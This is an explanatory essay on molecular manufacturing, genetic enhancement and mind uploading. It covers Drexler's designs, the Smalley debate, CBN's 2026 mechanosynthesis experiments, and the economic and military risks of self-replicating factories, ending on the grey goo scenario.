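# Molecular manufacturing, genetic enhancement and mind uploading: their benefits, their dangers and why they are hard to govern

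## Three technologies that superintelligence might deliver

Molecular manufacturing, genetic enhancement and mind uploading could greatly improve human life but could also do it lasting damage. People have written about all three for decades, mostly as futurism, because the engineering looked so hard that few governments or companies had reason to plan for it. Progress in AI gives them a reason, because if machines become better than people at research, inventions that seemed a century away could arrive within a few years of one another.

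Molecular manufacturing would build large products by placing molecular building blocks with atomic precision. Today's factories cut, cast and etch matter in bulk, and chemists mix substances and let the molecules collide. In a molecular factory, vast numbers of tiny machines would work side by side, each carrying molecules to chosen spots and bonding them there, until they had built something large enough to use. Living cells do something similar when they assemble proteins one amino acid at a time. Nobody has built such a factory yet.

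Genetic enhancement means changing or choosing genes to raise a trait, such as intelligence, above what a person would otherwise have had. It differs from treating disease, such as by repairing the faulty gene behind a blood disease, though some changes, such as lowering the risk of heart disease, could count as either. A clinic can test several embryos and let the parents pick the one with the most promising genes, and companies already sell a weak form of this service. A scientist could also edit the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and descendants could then inherit the change.

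An upload is a person's mind running on a computer. Making one depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Technicians would have to record the brain's structure in very fine detail, work out how its cells behave and run the resulting model. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. If uploading worked, a mind could outlive its body, run faster than a brain and exist in several copies.

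### What AI adds

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including research. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected it to be the most important invention ever made because, unlike other inventions, it would do research itself. It would do so with superhuman efficiency and so bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field.

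A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress once AI does most research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term, with a century of progress in a decade as the yardstick. How steep the rise could be depends partly on how much research has to wait for slow physical experiments.

A technology changes little until it is deployed, meaning that people outside the laboratory use it. Deployment can take weeks or decades. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Golden rice, which was engineered to supply vitamin A, took about two decades to reach farmers' fields, and regulators and opponents of modified crops caused much of the delay. Faster research alone would not shorten this kind of delay.

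### One capability, two results

A technology is "double-edged", in the narrow sense used here, when the same capability produces both the benefit and the harm, so nobody can remove the harm and keep the whole benefit. Printing is an example. Johannes Gutenberg's movable type mass-produced the Bible, and an improved version of the same technology later mass-produced *Mein Kampf*, as Bostrom (2006) points out in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*. The press was valuable because it would copy any text cheaply, and no adjustment to the machinery would have made it copy only the good ones. Refrigerators also had good and bad effects, but they were not double-edged in this sense. The gases that once cooled them damaged the ozone layer, but cooling did not require those particular gases, and manufacturers switched to others.

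The capability that makes each of the three technologies useful also makes it dangerous. A factory that can build almost any object from molecules can build both medical devices and weapons. If scientists learn which genes raise intelligence, parents can use that knowledge to help a child, and a government can use it to breed a ruling class. An uploaded mind could survive the body's death because its file can be copied, but whoever holds the file could also copy it against the person's wishes.

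Designers could limit misuse, for example by building a molecular factory that accepts only approved designs. But this lock would restrict only one machine, and anyone who understood how the machine worked could build another without the lock. Safety would then depend on who has the knowledge and equipment, and on what rules they must follow.

### From Drexler's hopes to Joy's alarm

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized molecular manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines that would make almost anything cheaply and cure almost any disease. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote the foreword and called Drexler's thinking "technically sound". Drexler also wrote at length about the dangers, above all the danger that artificial organisms would copy themselves and crowd out natural ones.

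Bill Joy, later chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was an early reader. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that the book had at first calmed him, because if abundance was coming, he did not need to stay up all night solving present problems. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines. The next summer a physicist told Joy that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

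Joy's essay concerned genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and under robotics he included the hope of "downloading our consciousnesses" into machines. He compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb required rare materials, closely guarded information and a large programme, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Their products, unlike bombs, could also copy themselves. And because companies were developing the technologies for profit, no one could confine the military part to national laboratories, as governments had partly managed to do with nuclear research.

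Joy then considered possible defences but trusted none of them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of artificial immune system for the living world that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that the shield might attack the living world itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that compliance would be much harder to check for commercial technologies.

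Joy thought the breakthrough to Drexler's machines was quite likely within twenty years, and he expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010. Neither happened. In a reply to him, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant for every house, while pessimists predicted apocalypse. The comparison is a fair warning about predicting dates, but it weakens Joy's claim about knowledge and replication less, because that claim would hold whenever the technology came.

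The computer designer Danny Hillis gave Joy a different answer, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. People have got used to a great deal, and Hillis may be right about any technology that takes fifty years to spread. But his answer assumes gradual change, and a technology explosion would leave people much less time to adjust.

### Accident, misuse and ordinary use

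Joy wrote of "accidents and abuses". An accident is a result that nobody wants, such as a replicator escaping from a laboratory or an edit to an embryo's DNA having an effect that its makers missed. An abuse is deliberate, like the "White Plague" that was Joy's main fear about genetic engineering. He took the phrase from a novel in which a grieving biologist designs a disease to kill selected victims.

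His essay also contains an example that fits neither word. If human beings re-engineered themselves into several unequal species, he wrote, they would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This could happen without any laboratory making a mistake or any parent wishing anyone ill, because each parent would only want a capable child. Harm of this sort results when everyone uses a technology as intended, and it has a long history. For example, in Bostrom's account, population exploded when agriculture began, while nutrition and the quality of life declined, at least at first.

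The remedies also differ. Testing and containment reduce accidents, and limits on access reduce misuse. Neither does much to prevent a harm that careful, well-meaning and licensed users produce together. To prevent that, a society would first have to agree that the outcome was bad, and then either adopt a rule that binds all users or make the choice less attractive.

### Why the effects are hard to foresee

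Such agreement requires some idea of what is coming. The reference page *Technological revolution* on the discussion site LessWrong defines a technological revolution as a dramatic social change that a new technology brings about relatively quickly. *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark* (Bostrom, 2007) gives three reasons why such a revolution is hard to judge at its start.

The long-term effects of new technologies are hard to predict. Gutenberg's press helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution. Alarmed by the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the United States founded a military research agency in 1958, and that agency's computer network later became the internet. An ethics panel could not have predicted these results, partly because many of them depended on later inventions that the original ones made possible.

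Bostrom's second difficulty is the role of human agency. People's choices bring about a technological revolution, but it is unclear how far any one person can steer it. A scientist who refuses to take part may only leave the work to a rival. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, believed they were racing Hitler. It is therefore much less obvious what an inventor, a funder or a voter ought to do than what the world as a whole ought to do.

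The remaining difficulty is that technological revolutions reshape culture, and perhaps human nature, and so change the values people use to judge the result. According to LessWrong's summary, earlier revolutions changed how people relate to the natural world. Enhancement and uploading could directly change mortality, memory, mood and intelligence. People who had lived as uploads for a century might well approve of the change, but their approval would be weak evidence that anyone alive today should want it.

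Forecasting can still be useful. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) proposes that ethicists keep within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that they can understand reasonably well from what they know of present AI and society. Embryo choice is well within such a horizon, since the clinics and customers already exist. A society of copied minds is at its edge or beyond it, so predictions about one deserve much less confidence.

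### From futurism to an AI company

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" while working out what it would require of governments. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, described something close to superintelligence in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer.

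Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out, and he quotes it at length. He calls it prescient but too pessimistic, and he rejects giving up whole areas of technology. He shares Joy's worry about attacks by small groups, and he explains why these have been rare. The people able to make a plague have mostly been highly trained, with careers to lose, and hardly any of them wanted to make one. AI could give that ability to someone who does want to.

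Late in the essay, under "indirect effects", Amodei discusses enhancement and uploads. He supposes that people have already dealt with rogue AI, terrorism, tyranny and economic upheaval, and asks what could still go wrong if a century of progress took place in a decade. Medicine might greatly lengthen life. Scientists might learn to raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology. He hopes for good results, but warns that efforts to make people smarter might also make them "more unstable or power-seeking", which would be an accident in the sense above. Uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but they carry risks he finds "disquieting". He does not include molecular manufacturing among these examples.

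The passage is weak evidence about the technologies themselves. Amodei gives uploads one sentence, does not explain how AI would produce them, and sells the product whose power he is describing. The passage does show that the head of a company trying to build such AI thinks these outcomes are worth planning for. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, and Amodei does propose specific measures for bioweapons and lost jobs. But for enhancement and uploads, he offers only the hope that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent the problems.

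Whether that hope is enough depends on the technology, and four questions apply to each. What benefits would it bring, and to whom? What harm could it do, and would that harm come from accidents, misuse or ordinary use? How near is it, judging by what laboratories and companies had achieved by 2026? Who, if anyone, could stop it, such as a regulator that licenses clinics, the few firms that make an essential machine, or the parties to a treaty? The last two questions are linked, because a technology is usually easiest to stop or redirect while it is still too far off for anyone to be sure what it will do.

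## Molecular manufacturing: how it would work and whether it can be built

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described for a general audience what molecular manufacturing might do. His *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to show engineers that it could work. The book calculates from known physics how stiff, fast and reliable molecular machines could be, and only its last two chapters discuss how to build the first ones. For thirty years supporters and critics argued over what such calculations could prove. In 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, settled part of the argument by carrying out some of the chemical reactions that the proposal needs.

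### From one bond to a factory

The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, forming chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Chemists who let molecules collide in a liquid or gas control the product by choosing substances, temperatures and catalysts that favour the reaction they want. Drexler proposed instead to fix a reactive molecule to the end of a tool and hold it against one spot on a workpiece, at a set angle, until a bond forms. When the tool pulls away, one of its own bonds breaks, leaving a fragment on the workpiece. Because the tool touches only that spot, an identical spot a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) away does not react.

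The tool has to keep still enough to hit its target. Heat makes every object tremble, and the typical size of the tremble in one direction is √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm that holds the tool. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres, well within the 0.1-nanometre precision Drexler wanted. An arm a hundred times softer trembles by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Drexler therefore designed his machines in extremely stiff, diamond-like materials. He put them in a vacuum so that stray molecules could not react with the exposed tools.

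The rest of the design resembles a conventional factory. Drexler summarized it in an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Computers control the machinery, conveyors carry the parts, and positioning devices of various sizes join small parts into larger ones. If each stage doubled the length of the parts, they would grow from a nanometre to a metre in about thirty stages. The factory contains no living cells or swarms of roaming nanobots. Its products could include the parts of another factory.

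Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a grant-making foundation's review of the field, reproduces Drexler's main performance estimates. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). The parts would have a tensile strength above 50 billion pascals, more than twenty times that of ordinary high-strength steel. A computer's logic gate would be about two nanometres across. Drexler argued that the devices would be fast because they are small, since a moving part shrunk by a factor of a million can repeat its motion a million times as often.

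### Why one tool is never enough

One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single tool that placed one atom a second would need 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to build a gram, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. At Drexler's million operations a second, it would still need 1.6 billion years.

Molecular manufacturing could build large objects quickly only by running enormous numbers of tools at once. A kilogram contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a tool working at Drexler's speed places 10¹⁰ of them in 10,000 seconds. Building the kilogram in that time would take 5 × 10¹⁵ tools if each operation added one atom. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts Drexler's assembler arm at four million atoms. If those atoms were carbon, 5 × 10¹⁵ arms would weigh about 0.4 grams. The conveyors, computers and housing would weigh more, but the number of arms is not an obstacle in itself.

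Making the arms is harder, because no ordinary factory could produce five quadrillion of anything to atomic precision. The arms would have to either form by themselves, as some biological molecules do, or be made by other arms. Starting from a single arm, about 52 doublings would be enough. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces an estimate that a machine of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in a thousand seconds. This estimate is simple division, and it assumes that such a machine exists and rarely makes a mistake.

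In a debate on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the chemist Martin Moskovits objected that building large objects from molecules would take too long. Ralph Merkle, a long-standing supporter of Drexler's ideas, pointed to ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells and together build whole animals and plants. Merkle's example shows that slow molecular tools can make large things if there are enough of them. But ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, so the example doesn't show whether similar tools could build things out of diamond.

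### Smalley's objections

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules and championed government funding for nanotechnology. His *Scientific American* article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) said that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" appear. *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, a mailing-list post by Finney (2001), quotes Smalley's two main reasons.

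Smalley argued that a robot would need a separate arm for each nearby atom to control a reaction, because a chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it. The arms are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit into a space one nanometre across, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the robot often could not release it in the right place.

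Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would carry reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. He argued that a machine could do precise chemistry without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do. His reply fairly described what *Nanosystems* proposed. The mistake was more understandable for readers of *Engines of Creation*, which described machines adding atoms "a few at a time" in almost any stable pattern.

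Smalley then took up the comparison with enzymes, writing that they work in water and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He overstated enzymes' dependence on water, because biochemists had been running them in nearly dry solvents since the 1980s. In any case, Drexler's factory would use neither enzymes nor water. Its conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups next to the reaction site would do some of what a solvent or catalyst normally does.

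Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want", because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and the arm controls only a few of them. Drexler had already said that if one combination failed, a designer could change the molecules, the positions or the target. Smalley expected that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

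Neither man could settle this by argument, because only experiments can show how long the list is. The letters ended with Smalley complaining that Drexler and his supporters had "scared our children".

### What the 2006 review found

At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Research Council examined the proposal in 2006, devoting four pages to it in a wider review of the government's nanotechnology programme. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not accept them as a reliable forecast. It wrote that the range of reactions, speed, error rate and energy efficiency that such a factory could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the abstract models.

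The review neither endorsed nor dismissed molecular manufacturing, though supporters sometimes cite it as an endorsement and critics cite it as a dismissal. A factory needs thousands of kinds of parts to work together, and calculating that each part obeys the laws of physics does not give the error rate of the whole. In *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Drexler said that leaders of the field in Washington had pressed first to prevent the review and then for a negative verdict, and that the recommendation to fund research disappeared from the executive summary. He was hardly a neutral witness, but the recommendation did have little effect. Nine years after the review, Open Philanthropy still found no focused research programme.

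Britain's Royal Society had been harsher in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Its discussion relied on the Drexler-Smalley letters, one technical paper and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. A decade later, Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists, including Drexler. Most thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle, but the five disagreed about which materials it could handle and how soon it might come.

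### Placing carbon and removing silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap. The current depends steeply on the distance, so the instrument can map the surface atom by atom as the tip moves over it. The tip can also move atoms, and in 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003, the year of the letters, a Japanese group used a related instrument to lift single silicon atoms off a surface and put them back, which Rintamaki considers one of the most important results in the field's history. But researchers could rarely be sure how the last few atoms of a tip were arranged, and touching the surface could rearrange them, so reactions were hard to repeat.

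Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved the problem by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. They work at CBN, a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company that also receives money from the Canadian government. Their probe is a blunt silicon pyramid, which they heat to 1,200°C until its end forms a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. The sharp points are molecules that they scatter over a flat piece of silicon facing the probe. Each molecule has a rigid cage standing on three legs. At the top, a germanium atom carries two carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. As the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule produces an image of the probe's flat end. The same molecule can then act as a tool that works on the end of the probe.

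The team began by removing single hydrogen atoms from the workpiece. A voltage knocked the iodine cap off a tool and left the two carbon atoms highly reactive. The operators lined the tool up with one hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and brought the two sides together. If nothing happened, they tried again 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer. According to the team's calculations, pushing is enough because it lowers the energy barrier that keeps the hydrogen in place. The barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts at the larger separation they modelled, but it shrinks to nothing as the gap narrows, so the atom crosses even at a few degrees above absolute zero.

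*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reported adding atoms by the same method. The team worked at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, on silicon coated with hydrogen to keep it from reacting. They first removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon. The tool, which carried two carbon atoms attached to germanium, then approached until one of the carbons bonded to the exposed silicon. As the tool withdrew, the bond between the carbon and the germanium broke. According to the team's simulations, the two-carbon unit then tipped over and bonded to the second exposed silicon atom, forming a small bridge.

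The operators moved to a fresh tool for each unit. They placed nine units, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added units to ones already on the surface, which produced four-carbon chains that no one had reported before. The structures stayed intact for days or weeks at that temperature.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) described what happened when the same tool was used on bare silicon, without the hydrogen covering. The tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and in many other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out. The team used this failure as the basis for a second tool, designed to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon unit more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, both at 4 kelvin and at 77 kelvin, a temperature that liquid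 nitrogen can maintain. The team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms.

| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a two-carbon unit | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second unit beside it | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one of the pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
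| Extend the other to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Place a two-carbon unit | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove one silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove one silicon atom, redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These success rates are high for a laboratory experiment but low for manufacturing. The four carbon steps on hydrogen-covered silicon form a sequence that ends with two four-carbon chains side by side. If the errors are independent, the sequence succeeds about 70% of the time. At the basic step's 93% success rate, a run of 100 placements would finish without an error about once in a thousand attempts. Even a step that succeeded in all 100 trials could have a true failure rate of 3 or 4%. Drexler had predicted that mechanosynthesis would be as reliable as switching operations in a computer, which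 fail far less often than that. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues made a start by removing a silicon atom that had come loose and stayed on the surface.

The evidence that the right atoms ended up in the right places is good but indirect. The teams compared their images with simulated ones and watched how each tool's own images changed after it lost its carbon. Allis (2026), in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, describes a further check, in which CBN researchers made the same carbon pairs another way, by using electrons to strip hydrogen from acetylene. All this work comes from one company, which has filed patents, hopes to sell the technology and keeps the data behind the June paper private.

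### How much of the dispute this settles

Allis, a principal scientist at CBN, writes that the 2026 experiments resolved the debate over feasibility. They do answer much of Smalley's criticism. The tools released their carbon in more than nine out of ten attempts, so the "sticky fingers" problem is not a fundamental barrier. Whether a tool releases its carbon depends on its design, as the tool with carbon in place of germanium showed. The operators also didn't need an arm for every nearby atom, because the silicon crystal held its own atoms in place. They worked in a vacuum and on silicon, which Smalley had said enzymes could never make.

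His warning about unwanted reactions has held up better. On bare silicon, the simple push that Smalley described gave the intended result about half the time. The success rate rose only when the chemists prepared the surface with hydrogen, which left the carbon few other places to bond. The list of reliable reactions has also grown slowly, and so far CBN has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, attach carbon to silicon and attach carbon to carbon.

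A result from Cowie and colleagues supports the 2006 committee. They calculated that the two competing bonds were almost equally strong, at 5.20 electronvolts for carbon to germanium and 5.14 for carbon to silicon. If anything, the slightly stronger germanium bond should have kept the carbon on the tool, but the carbon nearly always stayed on the workpiece. Nobody could have predicted that success rate from the calculated bond strengths, and *Nanosystems* relies on calculations for machines far more complicated than one tool.

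Most of the remaining obstacles concern production, which Smalley hardly addressed in his two main objections. The CBN procedure is slow because the operators stop to take a new image after each small approach. It is also serial, with one tool working on one spot at a time. An instrument with moving parts the size of a hand cannot perform a million operations a second. A molecular arm perhaps could, but nobody has built one.

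Each tool also delivers its carbon only once, after which the operators move on to a fresh molecule. A factory would have to reload its tools millions of times without damaging them, and the reloading reactions would need to be as reliable as the building reactions.

The structures built so far are nearly flat. The tallest are short carbon chains that arch over a groove in the silicon, far from a block of diamond or a gear. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to a factory: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a first object large enough to see. CBN has clearly passed the first and begun the second. Higher temperatures also make the work harder. By the formula for thermal tremble, an arm of the same stiffness trembles about twice as much at room temperature as at 77 kelvin, and about nine times as much as at 4 kelvin.

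### The route through proteins and DNA

Self-assembly can produce molecular structures in far larger numbers than a microscope can, but with much coarser control. In a technique called DNA origami, a chemist chooses DNA sequences that will fold into a planned shape when mixed in water. One small batch yields about a trillion copies, according to Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, and researchers have already made boxes, gears and rotors this way. A typical flat DNA structure has about 200 points where a chemist can attach something, and they lie six or seven nanometres apart, about forty times the length of a chemical bond.

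Drexler has favoured this kind of route since 1981, when he proposed that designed proteins could form machines to position reactive molecules. In the version he later described to Open Philanthropy, an early machine would resemble a 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Its head, controlled by light signals, would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. At chosen points it would strip a protective group from the surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. By the tremble formula, the printer would be too soft to place small molecules accurately. But it could make somewhat stiffer parts for a better machine, which could make still stiffer parts, and so on until the machines no longer needed the liquid.

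The plan stalled for decades at protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and nobody could reliably choose a chain that would fold into a desired shape. AI has largely changed that. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other models generate sequences for new shapes. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that the main obstacle to his 1981 route has now "melted away".

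He is right about protein design, but that was only the first obstacle. Drexler writes that the chain of developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage, so AI would set the pace. The CBN work gives some reason to doubt this, because its chemists had to make and test each tool before they knew what it would do. Richard Jones, a physicist who has written at length on Drexler's ideas, told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out. The physicist Philip Moriarty was more hopeful about starting with hard materials and scanning probes, as CBN has done.

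Drexler told Beckstead in 2014 that a well-funded and well-organized programme might succeed within ten years, and that without one the technology would take a long time. He also said that people who knew what to look for would see it coming, because nanostructures would first become stiffer and machines would gain more moving parts. CBN builds on silicon, which is stiff, but nothing it has built so far has a moving part.

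## Molecular manufacturing: abundance, weapons and plans for control

If anyone builds a molecular factory, it might fit on a desktop and use its owner's design files to turn cheap chemicals, mostly carbon compounds, into a wide range of products. Most of the hopes for the technology depend on those products being cheap, and most of the fears are about how fast the factories could multiply.

### What cheap, precise production would give

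Drexler calculated that molecular machinery could carry out 10¹⁶ computer instructions per second per watt, Open Philanthropy reports. The most efficient supercomputers of 2025 managed about 7 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per watt. Instructions and calculations are different units, but the gap is more than a hundred-thousandfold, so much of it would remain in a fairer comparison. Parts as strong as Drexler predicted would also make vehicles lighter. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, expect this to matter a great deal in space travel, where the cost of lifting material off the Earth rules out most projects.

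Proponents hope for large medical benefits but give no numbers. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler and two co-authors, describes devices that would attack one kind of microbe without affecting the rest of the body, and others that would operate on single cells. A factory could make such devices cheaply once someone had designed them, but researchers would still have to find out which molecules in a diseased cell to change. Drug companies already spend far more on that research, and on testing the results in patients, than on making the pills.

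Umbrello and Baum expect the largest gains in energy and climate. Molecular manufacturing might make solar cells cheap enough to replace fossil fuels by using common elements such as iron and sulphur instead of scarce ones such as gallium and indium. In 2018 they wrote that solar power was still too expensive to compete in most of the world. It has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity through ordinary manufacturing.

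Cheap machines would solve only part of the problem of carbon dioxide already in the air, because running them takes energy. Umbrello and Baum cite an estimate that building enough capture units would take an industry no larger than car manufacturing, and that running them would use about 1% of the world's energy. That energy figure looks too low to cover all the carbon dioxide people emit. The physical minimum for separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from air is about 0.45 gigajoules, however good the machine. At that minimum, removing the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year would take about 3% of the world's energy. Present-day plants use at least ten times the minimum, though molecular machinery might come closer to it.

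A general increase in wealth may matter less than enthusiasts suppose. Umbrello and Baum expect the world to be richer by the time the technology arrives, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. They cite a psychologist's estimate that material conditions account for at most about a tenth of a person's happiness. If a few companies owned the factories, the workers those factories replaced could end up poorer.

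### Thirty doublings

If a one-kilogram factory can build its own mass in an hour, and every new factory does the same, there will be about a tonne of factories after ten hours, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. There will be about a thousand tonnes after twenty hours and about a million after thirty, with half of that mass built in the last hour. Drexler estimated that a stock of factories would take longer to double, just under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, thirty doublings take about three and a half days.

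The supply of energy would limit this growth. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials gives off about 100 million joules of heat per kilogram, unless designers put efficiency first. At that rate the thirtieth doubling, which adds half a million tonnes in an hour, would draw about 14 trillion watts, some four times the world's average electricity output. A factory connected to a large, one-gigawatt power station could double for about fifteen hours, until it weighed roughly 36 tonnes. After that it could add only 36 tonnes an hour, and would take about three years to reach a million tonnes. Even so, a plant less than a day old could make 36,000 one-kilogram devices an hour.

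### Armies, trade and inspectors

A government can judge a rival's strength by counting its ships, aircraft and missiles, because building more takes years. *Unbounding the Future* warns that molecular manufacturing could take a weapon from working prototype to mass production within days. A count of a rival's existing weapons would then be a poor guide to what it might have a month later.

Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American research group, told Open Philanthropy that a country with a long enough lead in molecular manufacturing might gain a decisive military advantage. One country might also use force to stop another from gaining that advantage. Each side would know this, so each would have a reason to act early. Nuclear rivals have less reason to do so, because each expects enough of its weapons to survive a first strike to retaliate.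 Nobody knows whether enough would survive against an opponent whose arsenal could double in hours.

Umbrello and Baum think people may have overstated the danger of an arms race. They point out that of about 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two ran an open-ended race. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because bomb fuel is scarce and hard to make, which kept most countries out. Molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) notes is everywhere. Open Philanthropy guessed that molecular manufacturing would also make it much easier to produce centrifuges for enriching uranium, which would lower the barrier to nuclear weapons too.

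Countries that made most goods at home from common chemicals would buy less from one another, and so would lose less by going to war. Mike Treder, the Center's other co-founder, discussed China's position in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that China might welcome an end to poverty and pollution but could face violent unrest once foreigners stopped buying its products. Any country that depends on exporting manufactured goods would have the same problem. How much trade helps to prevent war is less certain, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

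Arms inspectors would have to look for factories and design files as well as finished weapons. Desktop factories and files are easy to hide, but power use and waste heat are harder to conceal. If making a kilogram of product takes 100 million joules, a secret factory running on one megawatt, about what 800 American homes use, could make 36 kilograms an hour. An industrial-scale factory would need a power station, and its waste heat would be visible in infrared. Jacobstein adds that better sensors could make treaties easier to check, at least when the inspectors have more advanced technology than the people they inspect. The leading country could then check everyone else, but the others would have to trust that it was complying.

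### The rise and retreat of grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might start it. The scenario became known as "grey goo", and many people knew nothing else about molecular manufacturing.

Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out how fast such replicators could spread. He put the smallest plausible one at about 70 million atoms and its copying time at about 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them, the descendants of a single replicator would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

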